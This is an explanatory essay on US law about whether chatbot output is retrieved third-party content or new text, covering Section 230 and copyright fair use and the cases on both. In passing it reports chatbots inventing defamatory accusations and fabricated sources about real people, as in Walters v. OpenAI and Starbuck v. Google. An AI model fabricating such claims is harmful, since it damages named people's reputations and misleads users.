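# Do AI models retrieve their training data or generate something new, and does it matter legally?

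## What are the two legal claims, and how does a model produce a sentence?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content on request. Its best-known products are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Each runs on a language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time after its developers have trained it on an enormous body of existing writing. Because the model draws on what other people wrote, it is natural to describe its output either as their content passed along or as something new. In the United States, the first description helps a company facing a claim over harmful statements, and the second helps a company facing a copyright claim.

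Suppose someone asks a chatbot why so many New York taxi drivers went bankrupt. The chatbot answers: "Officials let the price of taxi permits climb far beyond what a driver could earn back, and lenders urged drivers to borrow the full amount. When prices collapsed, the drivers still owed the money."

One can describe this answer as a report, because journalists investigated the taxi trade and published what they found, the developers trained the model on such articles, and the chatbot now tells the user what the journalists wrote. One can equally describe it as a new text, because nobody had put those two sentences together before and the chatbot composed them for this user's question.

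If the chatbot's answer falsely accused a named lender of forging loan papers, the lender could sue for defamation. The company behind the chatbot would want to call the accusation someone else's information, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for information that others provide. If a newspaper sued the same company for copying its articles to train the chatbot, the company would want to call the chatbot's sentences new. New text supports a defence of fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's permission.

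### Section 230: information from someone else

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996. Its central sentence, paragraph (c)(1), reads, "No provider or user of an interactive computer service shall be treated as the ..." A newspaper that prints a reader's libellous letter is ordinarily liable for it much as if its own staff had written it. Section 230 removes that liability for online services, and the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes the rule as a federal immunity for publishing another person's content online.

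Ryan (2024), in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, says the immunity has three conditions. The defendant must provide an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the harmful information, and that information must come from another information content provider. A chatbot company can probably meet the first condition. The statutory definition includes makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and Ryan thinks many generative systems meet that definition.

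The third condition is the hard one because paragraph (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. Two parties can both be providers of the same statement, so a company that helped create or develop it gains nothing by showing that someone else did too. Courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In January 2026, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, in the magazine Reason, still described the position of generative AI under this law as unclear.

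Section 230 does not protect companies from federal copyright claims. Under paragraph (e)(2), nothing in the section is to "limit or expand any law pertaining to intellectual property", which includes federal copyright law. A company facing such a claim therefore cannot rely on Section 230 by arguing that the infringing words came from somebody else. It needs a defence from copyright law itself, which is why the two descriptions usually appear in different lawsuits.

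### Copyright: expression, similarity and fair use

A copyright owner who sues must prove both ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original parts of the work, according to a 1991 Supreme Court decision quoted in the Authors Alliance's *On Memorization*. The second requirement limits the claim because copyright protects expression, the particular form an author gave to ideas or facts, and not the ideas or facts themselves. Section 102(b) of the copyright title of the U.S. Code states this rule, and the House committee that reported the bill explained that others may use the "ideas or information revealed by the author's work". A chatbot may report that permit prices collapsed and drivers went bankrupt, because the newspaper owns only the sentences in which its reporters told the story.

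Copying need not be exact to infringe. Courts look for substantial similarity by asking whether an ordinary observer would find that one work takes enough of the other's expression. No fixed number of words decides this. *The Files Are in the Computer* (2024), an essay on memorization by the computer scientist Cooper and the law professor Grimmelmann, compares two cases. One court held that the phrase "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug was enough to infringe the copyright in the film. Another held that a longer phrase, "most personal sort of deodorant", was not protected by copyright.

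Even a substantially similar copy is lawful if the copying was fair use. Congress told courts to weigh four factors, which it listed in the U.S. Code under the heading *Limitations on exclusive rights*:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the copier used, and how substantial that part was;
4. the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value.

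The House committee wrote that each case "must be decided on its own facts", and courts have weighed the factors differently as technologies changed.

Lawyers argue most about the first factor, which covers whether a use is transformative. The leading authority is the Supreme Court's *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023). Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981, and Andy Warhol made a series of silkscreen portraits from her photograph. In 2016 Warhol's foundation licensed one of them to a magazine publisher for $10,000 to illustrate an issue about Prince. The foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning. The Court accepted that the portrait added new expression but still ruled for Goldsmith on the first factor, because her photograph and the licensed portrait served substantially the same commercial purpose of depicting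 Prince in magazines about him.

Under that decision, a use is transformative to the extent that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original, and courts must weigh the degree of difference against other factors, such as whether the use is commercial. New expression helps only as far as it bears on the purpose of the use. The Court set this limit because copyright owners also control adaptations, such as the film of a novel, and nearly every adaptation adds something new. The Court also said that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another.

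The novelty of a chatbot's sentences can therefore matter to both claims. It matters when someone claims that an answer infringes, because an answer that takes nobody's expression is not a copy. It matters less directly when someone claims that the training infringed. That claim is about the company's own copying, and the company points to the new sentences as evidence of what the copying was for. OpenAI does this in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed that September against the Authors Guild and a group of well-known novelists. It argues that it copied text to derive statistical patterns of language that a model can use to write new text, whereas the novelists wrote their books for people to read and enjoy.

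### How training sets the weights

OpenAI's brief argues one side of a case, but its outline of training matches Cooper and Grimmelmann's. Developers first gather text, between hundreds of billions and tens of trillions of words for a useful model. They remove duplicates and split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The model consists of up to trillions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that act like the coefficients of one very long equation. Before training, the weights are random, and so are the model's predictions.

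Training then repeats one cycle. The computer picks an excerpt at random, such as "drink red wine with", and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. In OpenAI's illustration, "chicken" receives 35% and "beef" 20%. The computer then compares the prediction with the word that actually followed, measures the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error on similar text.

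The loss measures the model's prediction error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. If the model gave "beef" a 20% probability and that was the real next word, the loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. Raising the probability to 21% would lower the loss to about 1.56. Each adjustment is tiny, but the cycle runs millions of times on different excerpts, and every excerpt adjusts the same weights. Later excerpts therefore tend to reinforce adjustments that capture something common to many sentences, such as the agreement of verbs with their subjects, and to reverse those that help with one sentence but worsen predictions for many others.

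Developers test the trained model on text they kept out of training. OpenAI calls the loss on this unseen text its core metric. A low loss is good evidence that the model has learned general patterns, since a program that had only stored its training excerpts would predict unfamiliar text badly. It is much weaker evidence that the model has memorized none of its training text, because a model can memorize some passages and still predict new text well.

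After this stage, which developers call pretraining, a second round of training teaches the model to hold a conversation and refuse certain requests. This round changes the weights again, but the model still predicts one token at a time.

### How a model writes

When a user types a question, the software converts it into tokens and runs them through the model's trained weights. The model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate sampling procedure picks one. The software adds that token to the text and runs the longer text through the weights to get the next one. In OpenAI's example, "she served beef and" becomes "she served beef and carrots" and, some steps later, "she served beef and carrots with a glass of red wine".

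The sampling procedure determines how much the output varies. The simplest one always picks the most probable token, so after "drink red wine with" it would write "chicken" every time. Most procedures pick at random in proportion to the probabilities. In a hundred runs, they would write "chicken" about 35 times and "beef" about 20 times, which is one reason the same question can get different answers. Random selection hardly matters when the model is nearly certain of the next token. In Cooper and Grimmelmann's example, a model trained on fairy tales will almost surely continue "once upon a" with "time".

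The software does not open any documents during this process. The training texts are not attached to the model, so a chatbot that works from its weights alone cannot look anything up in them. In its brief, OpenAI puts this strongly, writing that the model "does not store any particular excerpt of training data during pretraining".

Some systems do consult documents while answering. OpenAI, for example, built a separate mechanism that lets its models browse the internet for relevant facts. In this process, called run-time retrieval, the system finds pages and gives them to the model to read, as if the user had pasted them into the question. The model then writes in the usual way, one token after another, with those pages included in its input. The word "retrieve" describes such a system literally but a model without this mechanism only loosely, although one important kind of output comes close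 to retrieval.

### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

A model can write out some of its training text word for word. OpenAI explains in its own brief that the opening of the Gettysburg Address appears in thousands of places in the training data, so the model learns to give each next word a very high probability, just as it does for a common idiom. The same can happen with a much-quoted passage from a novel. OpenAI adds that nothing in pretraining lets the model distinguish a stock phrase from a popular copyrighted sentence.

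Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish memorization, regurgitation, and extraction, which people often call by one name. A model has memorized a text in its training data if someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial part of that text. Regurgitation occurs when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted it. Extraction occurs when a user sets out to get such a copy and succeeds. Memorization therefore concerns the model's weights, which training sets before anyone enters a prompt, while regurgitation and extraction concern its outputs.

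A model can therefore contain a memorized passage that it never outputs. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, where Google permanently withholds one page in ten from view but keeps complete scans in its database. Similarly, a filter that blocks a chatbot from printing a passage changes what users see but not the model's weights.

The New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023, gives an example of regurgitation. According to the complaint, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was given the beginning of a Times investigation into the taxi trade, it reproduced hundreds more words of the article almost exactly. It shortened "signature yellow cabs" to "yellow cabs" and replaced "priorities" with "key initiatives". Other sentences differed by a word or two or not at all, and GPT-4 skipped two sentences. OpenAI replied that the Times had manipulated the model into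 this and that such prompting was "not typical or allowed user activity".

The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the lawsuit by arguing that anyone who measured a toothpick precisely enough and converted its length into code could "find" a Times article in it, so the Times might as well sue toothpick makers. Cooper and Grimmelmann's answer seems right. With a toothpick, the person who chooses how to measure and decode it supplies the entire article, and could find any other text just as easily. The Times supplied only the beginning of its article, and GPT-4 supplied the rest, which could only have come from its weights. Ruling out chance is harder when a passage is shorter or more predictable, and it takes careful testing.

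OpenAI says the model stores no excerpt, while Cooper and Grimmelmann say memorized text is "in the model." These statements conflict less than they seem to. The weights contain no file that an engineer could open and read, but Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that this doesn't matter for copyright, because the Copyright Act defines a copy by what one can get out of it. A film is still a copy after someone converts it to another format. They also argue that calling the model's contents "patterns" doesn't rebut their claim, since a sufficiently detailed pattern can describe any text perfectly.

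An output that is new in the researchers' sense may still infringe copyright. Cooper and Grimmelmann discuss pictures, made with an OpenAI image generator, of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. The scene was not in the training data, so the pictures are not memorized. But they show a recognizable character from someone else's films, and that similarity may have legal consequences.

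Retrieving and generating are not mutually exclusive at the level of the mechanism, because the same weights and sampling procedure produce both recited and novel text. The difference lies in the probabilities. As an illustration, if a model assigns a 99% probability to the next token of a famous speech at each of fifty successive steps, the chance that it writes out all fifty is 0.99^50, or about 60%. If the likeliest token at each step has only a 35% probability, the chance of any particular run of fifty tokens is below one in a billion trillion, and the output will almost certainly be a sequence nobody has written before. A single answer can contain both kinds of text. A chatbot might explain the taxi crisis in new sentences, reach a phrase from the Times that hundreds of websites had quoted, write the next thirty words exactly as the newspaper printed them, and then return to new sentences.

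## Are a chatbot's words information provided by someone else?

Suppose the lender whom a chatbot falsely accused of forging loan papers sues the company behind the chatbot. To win immunity under Section 230, the company must point to another information content provider as the source of the accusation. That could be the people whose writing went into the training data or the user who typed the prompt. Defenders of immunity often rely on both at once, but each claim needs its own evidence. An old blog post making the same accusation would support the claim about the training data but not the claim about the user, which would need something like a prompt that dictated the accusation.

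### The Roommates.com test

Courts would judge either claim by the material contribution test. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com*, decided in 2008 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The website matched people renting out rooms with people looking for one. It made users describe themselves by choosing from drop-down menus, and fair-housing groups alleged that the menus produced illegal discrimination. The company replied that its users had picked the answers. The court denied immunity for the menus but granted it for a box marked "additional comments", where users could write anything, including discriminatory remarks.

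The company had supplied both the menus and the box, so the court distinguished them by whether the company was responsible for what made the content unlawful. It gave the example of a website operator who edits a user's message. The operator keeps immunity after correcting the spelling, but loses it after deleting the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork, because the deletion makes the message libelous. In the later case *Kimzey v. Yelp*, the court distinguished the steps a publisher must take to display content from responsibility for what makes that content illegal. Lawyers call services that keep immunity under this test "neutral tools".

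### The case for immunity

The lawyer Jess Miers made the fullest early case that ChatGPT is such a tool in *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*, published by Techdirt in March 2023. She argued that ChatGPT writes nothing until a user prompts it and that the service does not encourage unlawful requests. OpenAI had added safeguards that block many of them. Miers therefore compared ChatGPT to the "additional comments" box. In her account, whatever the chatbot adds to the user's prompt comes from text that other people put on the web, and courts have long held that a service may rearrange other people's content by algorithm without becoming its creator.

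Miers's best precedents concern search engines. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, the Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 covered the snippets of text that Google's software generates for each search result. All of a snippet's material came from the page it described, though one could call the snippet separate content. In *Obado v. Magedson*, a court extended the immunity to autocomplete, which suggests how a user might finish a query. The plaintiff complained that the search engine had suggested damaging words beside his name, and the court answered that the suggestions showed only that other websites and users had made the connection. If Section 230 covers software that predicts the rest of a query from what other people have written, she could ask why it should not cover software that predicts the rest of a paragraph.

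A reader of the article objected in the comments that a model might apply a pattern from one context to material from another and reach a conclusion that nobody had published. Miers replied that the remixing argument "isn't the strongest" and that she would rather rely on the fact that the user starts the process by writing the query. She was unsure what would follow once an AI acted without human prompting.

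By December 2023 she was more cautious. In *Provider Liability for Generative AI Companies*, Miers and Philadelphia-Kossak (2023) wrote that companies could "perhaps" rely on Section 230 to the extent that outputs derive entirely from what third parties supplied. Both writers were then at Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. They also noted that courts were narrowing the immunity. In *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, for example, the Fourth Circuit had allowed claims over inaccurate reports that a company's software compiled from public records.

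Miers also argued on policy grounds that Section 230 is valuable to small companies mainly because it can end a lawsuit early, before the legal bills mount. Without it, a person could prompt a chatbot until it produced something unlawful and then sue over the result. Matt Perault, the technology policy scholar whose article she was answering, thought that Section 230 did not cover ChatGPT, but he shared this worry and expected companies without immunity to restrict their products or alter them state by state. These are reasons for Congress to protect chatbots, but they don't help a court decide whether somebody else provided a particular sentence.

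### The case against

Former congressman Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 with Senator Ron Wyden, told the Washington Post in 2023 that the section "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates content later challenged as illegal. Wyden has taken the same view. At the Supreme Court's oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a 2023 case about recommendation algorithms, Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that the section would not protect chatbots, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. None of these opinions binds a court. A legislator's account of a law decades after its passage carries little formal weight, and the justices decided *Gonzalez* without interpreting Section 230.

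The stronger objections concern the argument itself. The law professor Eugene Volokh answered the claim about remixing in *Large Libel Models?* (2023). According to the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, his point is that people also speak by rearranging words they have met before. If rearranging words made them someone else's, a columnist who invented a crime could claim that the accusation came from the dictionary. Section 230 covers "information" from another provider, and the information in a libel is the accusation. A newspaper can print "lender", "forged" and "loan papers" in separate true sentences without providing the information that this lender forged loan papers.

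The Daily Journal article concludes from this that the remix argument should fail whenever the plaintiff can prove that the false statement did not exist in any form before the chatbot produced it. The search precedents would still hold under that rule, because anyone can compare a snippet with the page it came from, and a search suggestion only reports what others have linked or typed. A chatbot that accuses a lender of forgery makes its own assertion, and there may be no page to compare it with unless the system consulted documents while answering.

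Volokh's other objection is that immunity would leave the victim with no one to sue. When a user posts a libel on Facebook, Section 230 protects Facebook, but the victim can still sue the user. Immunity for a libel that a chatbot composed would, he wrote in a passage that Reason quotes, "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". This objection applies most clearly to the claim about training data, because none of the millions of writers made the accusation. It also applies to the suggestion that the chatbot itself might be the other information content provider, since the statute defines a provider as a "person or entity" and a victim can collect nothing from a program. The objection has less force when a user dictated the accusation, because the victim can sue that user. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a conversation recorded that July,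 Volokh still argued that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

Miers has since changed her position. By January 2026 she was a law professor at the University of Akron, and she told Reason that chatbots are "tightly controlled" systems that reflect their developers' intentions. She now thinks chatbots do more than remix other people's content, because what they write carries the developers' own editorial framing. That makes the developers at least partial creators, which is enough to lose the immunity. She still thinks liability is hard to justify when a user deliberately gets around a company's reasonable safeguards. She proposes a new immunity written for generative AI, conceding that the existing one does not fit.

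### Applying the test to one accusation

The lender's case can come out differently depending on what the user typed and what the training data contained. Suppose first that a user asks only why so many taxi drivers went bankrupt, and the chatbot replies that the lender forged loan papers, which nobody has written before. The accusation makes the answer unlawful, and it came from neither the user nor any author in the training data. The model's weights and the sampling procedure produced it, and the company supplied both. The company would be in much the same position as the operator who deleted "not", particularly if the training data included reports that investigators had cleared the lender.

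Suppose instead that a blogger had made the accusation years earlier and the chatbot repeats the post nearly word for word. In that case someone else created the libel, and the company can fairly compare itself to a search engine showing a snippet. This is the best case for immunity based on training data, but the company would have to establish that the output closely matches the post.

The argument that the user provided the information is strongest when the user tells the chatbot to write a post saying that a lender forged loan papers. The accusation comes from the prompt, so the company has a good argument that it provided a writing tool. But the chatbot may well add details the user didn't supply, such as a date, a sum of money and the name of a guilty branch manager. If these are false, they may defame people the user never mentioned. A court would have to consider each statement in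 the post separately. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has suggested that the law might end up treating the user and the model as "some kind of co-creators". A co-creator has no immunity under the current statute.

### What the courts have decided

Most of the rulings on generative AI and Section 230 come from federal trial courts in California, and most were made on motions to dismiss. At that stage the judge assumes the complaint's factual allegations are true and decides whether the case may go on. A defendant who loses the motion can still disprove those allegations later.

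*Forrest v. Meta* (2024) arose from scam ads on Facebook that used the likeness of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest. Meta's software adjusted how the ads looked so that more people would click on them. The judge accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that this could contribute enough to the ads' illegality to defeat immunity.

In December 2024 a judge of the same court ruled the other way in *Ryan v. X Corp.*, where X had used AI to moderate content. The judge found no authority for the idea that a platform loses Section 230 protection by doing so. Crowell's *The pipe not the posts*, a law firm analysis, contrasts the case with *Forrest* to show that courts have ruled differently. The two rulings are easy to reconcile, since software that moderates a user's post has not written it.

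The closest thing to a direct test came on March 24, 2026, when Judge Richard Seeborg ruled in two cases against Meta over schemes to push up the price of Chinese penny stocks through Facebook ads. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes both cases. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates further text and images to promote an advertiser's message. A scammer might enter a promise of enormous weekly returns, and the tool would return ads containing that promise along with new language. Seeborg rejected Meta's Section 230 defence at that stage. He accepted that the tool would never have produced the language without the scammers' "inspiration", but held that "that language is still the creation of Meta".

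Seeborg dismissed the claims in the other case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, under Section 230. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the fraudulent ads widely, but on the facts alleged, the scammers alone had decided to use the plaintiffs' likenesses and invent their endorsements, and Meta had only distributed the result. The two cases had the same judge, the same defendant and the same kind of fraud, and the outcome depended on whether Meta's software had written any of the false statements. The *Bouck* ruling also bears on the claim about users, because the scammers had prompted the tool with their own fraudulent message and Meta still could not attribute all of the tool's output to them.

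Goldman's blog reads *Bouck* as possibly drawing a line between output that repeats material word for word, which Section 230 might still cover, and new output, which it would not. Seeborg did not have to decide whether Section 230 covers word-for-word repetition, and his ruling concerned allegations that were never proved. On June 11, 2026, he dismissed the case because a federal statute, the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, bars state-law suits of this kind over false statements that lead people to buy securities. The plaintiffs' claim that Meta helped write the ads had defeated its immunity in March, but it also led to the dismissal because, as Meta had pointed out, it meant they were suing over Meta's own false statements about a stock. In July, another judge of the same court dismissed two similar suits for the same reason.

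### Chatbot libel cases decided without Section 230

*Bouck* concerned an advertising tool. In the best-known libel case about a chatbot, *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company won, but not because of immunity. In 2023 Fred Riehl, the editor of a firearms website, gave ChatGPT a link to a gun-rights group's legal complaint and asked for a summary. As Miers and Philadelphia-Kossak recount it, ChatGPT could not open web pages and told him so. When he persisted, it invented a claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the group. Walters had no connection with the lawsuit. Riehl checked the claim with Walters and never published it, and neither man could get ChatGPT to repeat it in a new conversation.

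Neither Riehl nor the complaint he wanted summarized provided the information about Walters. Riehl supplied a link and a request, and the complaint did not mention Walters. Early in the case, OpenAI instead argued that ChatGPT had not published anything, because publication required one human to pass the words to another. Miers and Philadelphia-Kossak rejected the related argument that a tool for creating content cannot publish, because newspapers are also such tools.

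On May 19, 2025, a Georgia state court granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling made after the parties have gathered evidence. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court applied ordinary principles of fault and damages. It found that, given ChatGPT's warnings, no reasonable person in Riehl's position could have taken the output as fact, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors showed it had been neither negligent nor malicious. The decision helps developers who warn their users, but it doesn't support the claim that a chatbot's words are information provided by someone else.

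Google relied on *Walters* when the activist Robby Starbuck sued it in Delaware. Starbuck's complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools made about him between August and October 2025, including that he had been accused of raping a minor, had taken part in the January 6, 2021, Capitol riot, and had shot a man in the leg. He alleges that the tools also made up the sources they cited. If that is right, the accusations had no earlier author, and the remix argument would not apply to them.

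Google did not make that argument in its motion to dismiss. It argued that Starbuck had failed to plead damages, publication to other people, or actual malice, meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. For the purposes of the motion, it assumed that an AI output can be defamatory. In *Starbuck v. Google*, Judge Adams (2026) denied the motion on all three grounds on July 24. *Walters* did not help Google because the Georgia court had ruled on evidence about what warnings the reader saw, and the Delaware court did not yet have such evidence. Starbuck had also written to Google's legal department twice before the first of the 22 statements appeared, whereas Walters had not shown that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output was probably false.

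The ruling does not establish that Google defamed anyone. Delaware requires only that a plaintiff's account be reasonably conceivable, and Adams applied that standard generously. The judge even accepted as true, for now, a Google chatbot's reported statement that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google had objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe this one output and disbelieve the rest.

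### Which companies have claimed the immunity

Meta invoked Section 230 for AI-generated advertising in *Bouck*, and OpenAI has invoked it for ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI's formal answer in November 2025 argued that Section 230 bars their claims, according to an NBC News report reposted in 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. An answer commits a company to less than a motion does, because defendants usually list every defence they may want to use later.

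OpenAI has therefore made both claims, in different cases. It pleaded Section 230 against the Raine family, and in September 2026 it asked a court to find that its training on the novelists' books was fair use because models write new text. Meta has also pleaded Section 230, in *Bouck*, and fair use, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors over the training of its language models.

OpenAI has also publicly described ChatGPT's output as other people's information, without citing Section 230. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* reports that after a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, the company said ChatGPT had given the accused gunman facts anyone could find in public sources. The plaintiffs in a suit over the shooting told the court they expected a Section 230 defence. In a motion to dismiss a suit over the same shooting, OpenAI argued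 that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Other developers have avoided Section 230 in some of their most prominent cases. When the mother of a boy who had killed himself sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, the company relied on the First Amendment instead, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. Someone familiar with the case told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an admission that Section 230 was "probably not a valid defense" for chatbots. The omission is weak evidence of that, because a lawyer may leave out an available defence for tactical reasons.

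Image generators will test the claim about users more sharply. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes a suit by three Tennessee teenagers who say that Grok, xAI's chatbot, turned photographs of them into sexual images. A user who uploads a photograph and asks for such an image contributes a great deal to its illegality. But the photograph was lawful until the software altered it, so under the Roommates.com test xAI would still have to explain why its alteration was not a material contribution.

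### Appeals and legislation

Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen of Munger, Tolles & Olson (2026) observe that courts have become more reluctant to apply Section 230 in generative AI cases, at least on motions to dismiss. Congress could settle the matter. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from the immunity. The article in Reason opposed such a broad rule, partly because it would apply even when a user deliberately manipulated the system.

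Appeals courts may take some time to reach the question. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* (2026) that a company has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a trial judge denies it Section 230 immunity. Such an appeal is allowed only if, among other things, an appeal after final judgment would come too late to be of use. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) criticized the decision in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* because it makes early dismissal harder for small services as well as large ones. For AI developers sued in California's federal courts, the decision means that a ruling like the one in *Bouck* will usually stand until the case is over. A company that then wins on other grounds, as Meta did, has no reason to appeal that ruling.

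## Does a model transform the works it was trained on?

Fair use excuses particular acts of copying, so a court has to identify which act it is judging. A company that builds a chatbot may copy a novel at three points. Its engineers copy the whole text to assemble the training data and run the training. If the model memorizes passages, its weights may amount to another copy of them. The chatbot may also reproduce some of the novel's sentences in an answer. A court could excuse the training but hold the company liable for an answer that reproduces a chapter, or it could find the training unlawful even if the chatbot never reproduces any of the novel.

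In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York, who is hearing the consolidated lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, likewise treated collecting data, training on it and answering users as separate stages. Courts in five other cases have ruled on different acts.

| Case | Copying to train | Text held in the weights | Outputs |
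|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (California, June 2025) | Fair use, except for keeping a library of pirated books | Judge assumed the model held copies | Authors alleged no infringing outputs |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* (California, June 2025) | Fair use on the evidence presented | Judge had rejected a claim that the model was an adaptation of the books | At most 50 words from the plaintiffs' books |
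| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (Third Circuit, September 2026) | Not fair use | Not at issue | Only judicial opinions, which nobody owns |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Munich, November 2025) | Not the basis of the claim | Infringing copies | Infringing |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (London, November 2025) | Claim withdrawn | Not a copy | Copyright claim withdrawn |

### Bartz and Kadrey

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz*, three authors sued Anthropic. Judge William Alsup called the training "quintessentially" transformative because its purpose was to produce something different from the books, not to replace them. He assumed, as the authors contended, that each trained model retained compressed copies of their works. This did not change the result, because the authors did not claim that any infringing text had reached a user,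 and Anthropic had put filters between the model and the public. Alsup said that infringing outputs would have made it a different case.

Anthropic had also downloaded millions of pirated books to build a permanent library, and Alsup treated that as a separate use that was not fair. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims.

In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found the training highly transformative. Meta had taken steps to stop its models from reciting books, and the plaintiffs' experts could not get the models to produce more than 50 words from the plaintiffs' books. But Chhabria disagreed with Alsup about the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market.

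Chhabria's theory, called market dilution, is that a model trained on books can help people produce countless new books very quickly, and that these can reduce sales of human-written books. Even if the new books don't copy a sentence from anyone, a reader who buys a machine-written romance novel may buy one fewer from a human novelist, and Chhabria wrote that "indirect substitution is still substitution". If enough readers do this, fewer people will have a reason to write, which is the harm copyright exists to prevent. He thought this harm would often defeat fair use, however transformative the training was. Meta won because the plaintiffs had barely raised the point and had no useful evidence for it.

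Alsup had rejected the same idea, comparing the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. Copyright has never protected novelists from competition by other people's novels, and Chhabria acknowledged that his theory had never decided a case before. He replied that a model can produce far more than a class of schoolchildren, and far more cheaply. The judges therefore disagree about whether the fourth factor counts only sales lost to copied expression or every sale lost to a product that copying made possible. Since Meta won anyway, Chhabria's discussion of dilution was not necessary to his decision and binds no other court.

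### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

An appeals court has now ruled on AI training, though not on a language model that generates text. The case concerned Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each judicial opinion. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that would answer a lawyer's plain-language question with relevant passages from opinions.

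A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train Ross's legal search tool. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages, graded from "great" to "irrelevant", and the writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas found that 2,243 headnotes had been copied so closely that no reasonable juror could deny it, and he rejected Ross's fair use defence. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit called the ruling an abrupt shift, because Bibas had earlier thought that the training might qualify as fair use.

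The Third Circuit heard the appeal on June 11, 2026, and affirmed on September 29. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw. It advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2026) reports that Ross conceded at argument that "at some level" a user would find the two products the same.

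Ross lost even though its customers never saw a headnote. Its search engine generated no text and returned only passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns. So an AI company could still lose after showing that its outputs contain none of the plaintiff's text. But Ross built a single product to replace the service it copied from, whereas people use chatbots for many purposes, from recipes to computer code.

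Both sides of the wider dispute saw the ruling as important. Madigan (2026) gave the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance criticized the court's treatment of fair use and merger in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. The decision does not bind judges in New York or California.

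### OpenAI's case

The New York litigation could produce the first ruling on a general-purpose chatbot in a case where the judge has evidence of market harm. On September 4, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft asked Judge Stein to decide in their favour without a trial, and the authors and news publishers asked him to rule for them.

In its motion against the novelists, OpenAI claims it wanted only unprotected patterns of language, not the creative expression in their books. As evidence, it cites research papers it published years before the lawsuit and its practice of testing models on unfamiliar text. For this motion, it concedes that it trained some of its models on at least one of the novelists' books and that the books are creative.

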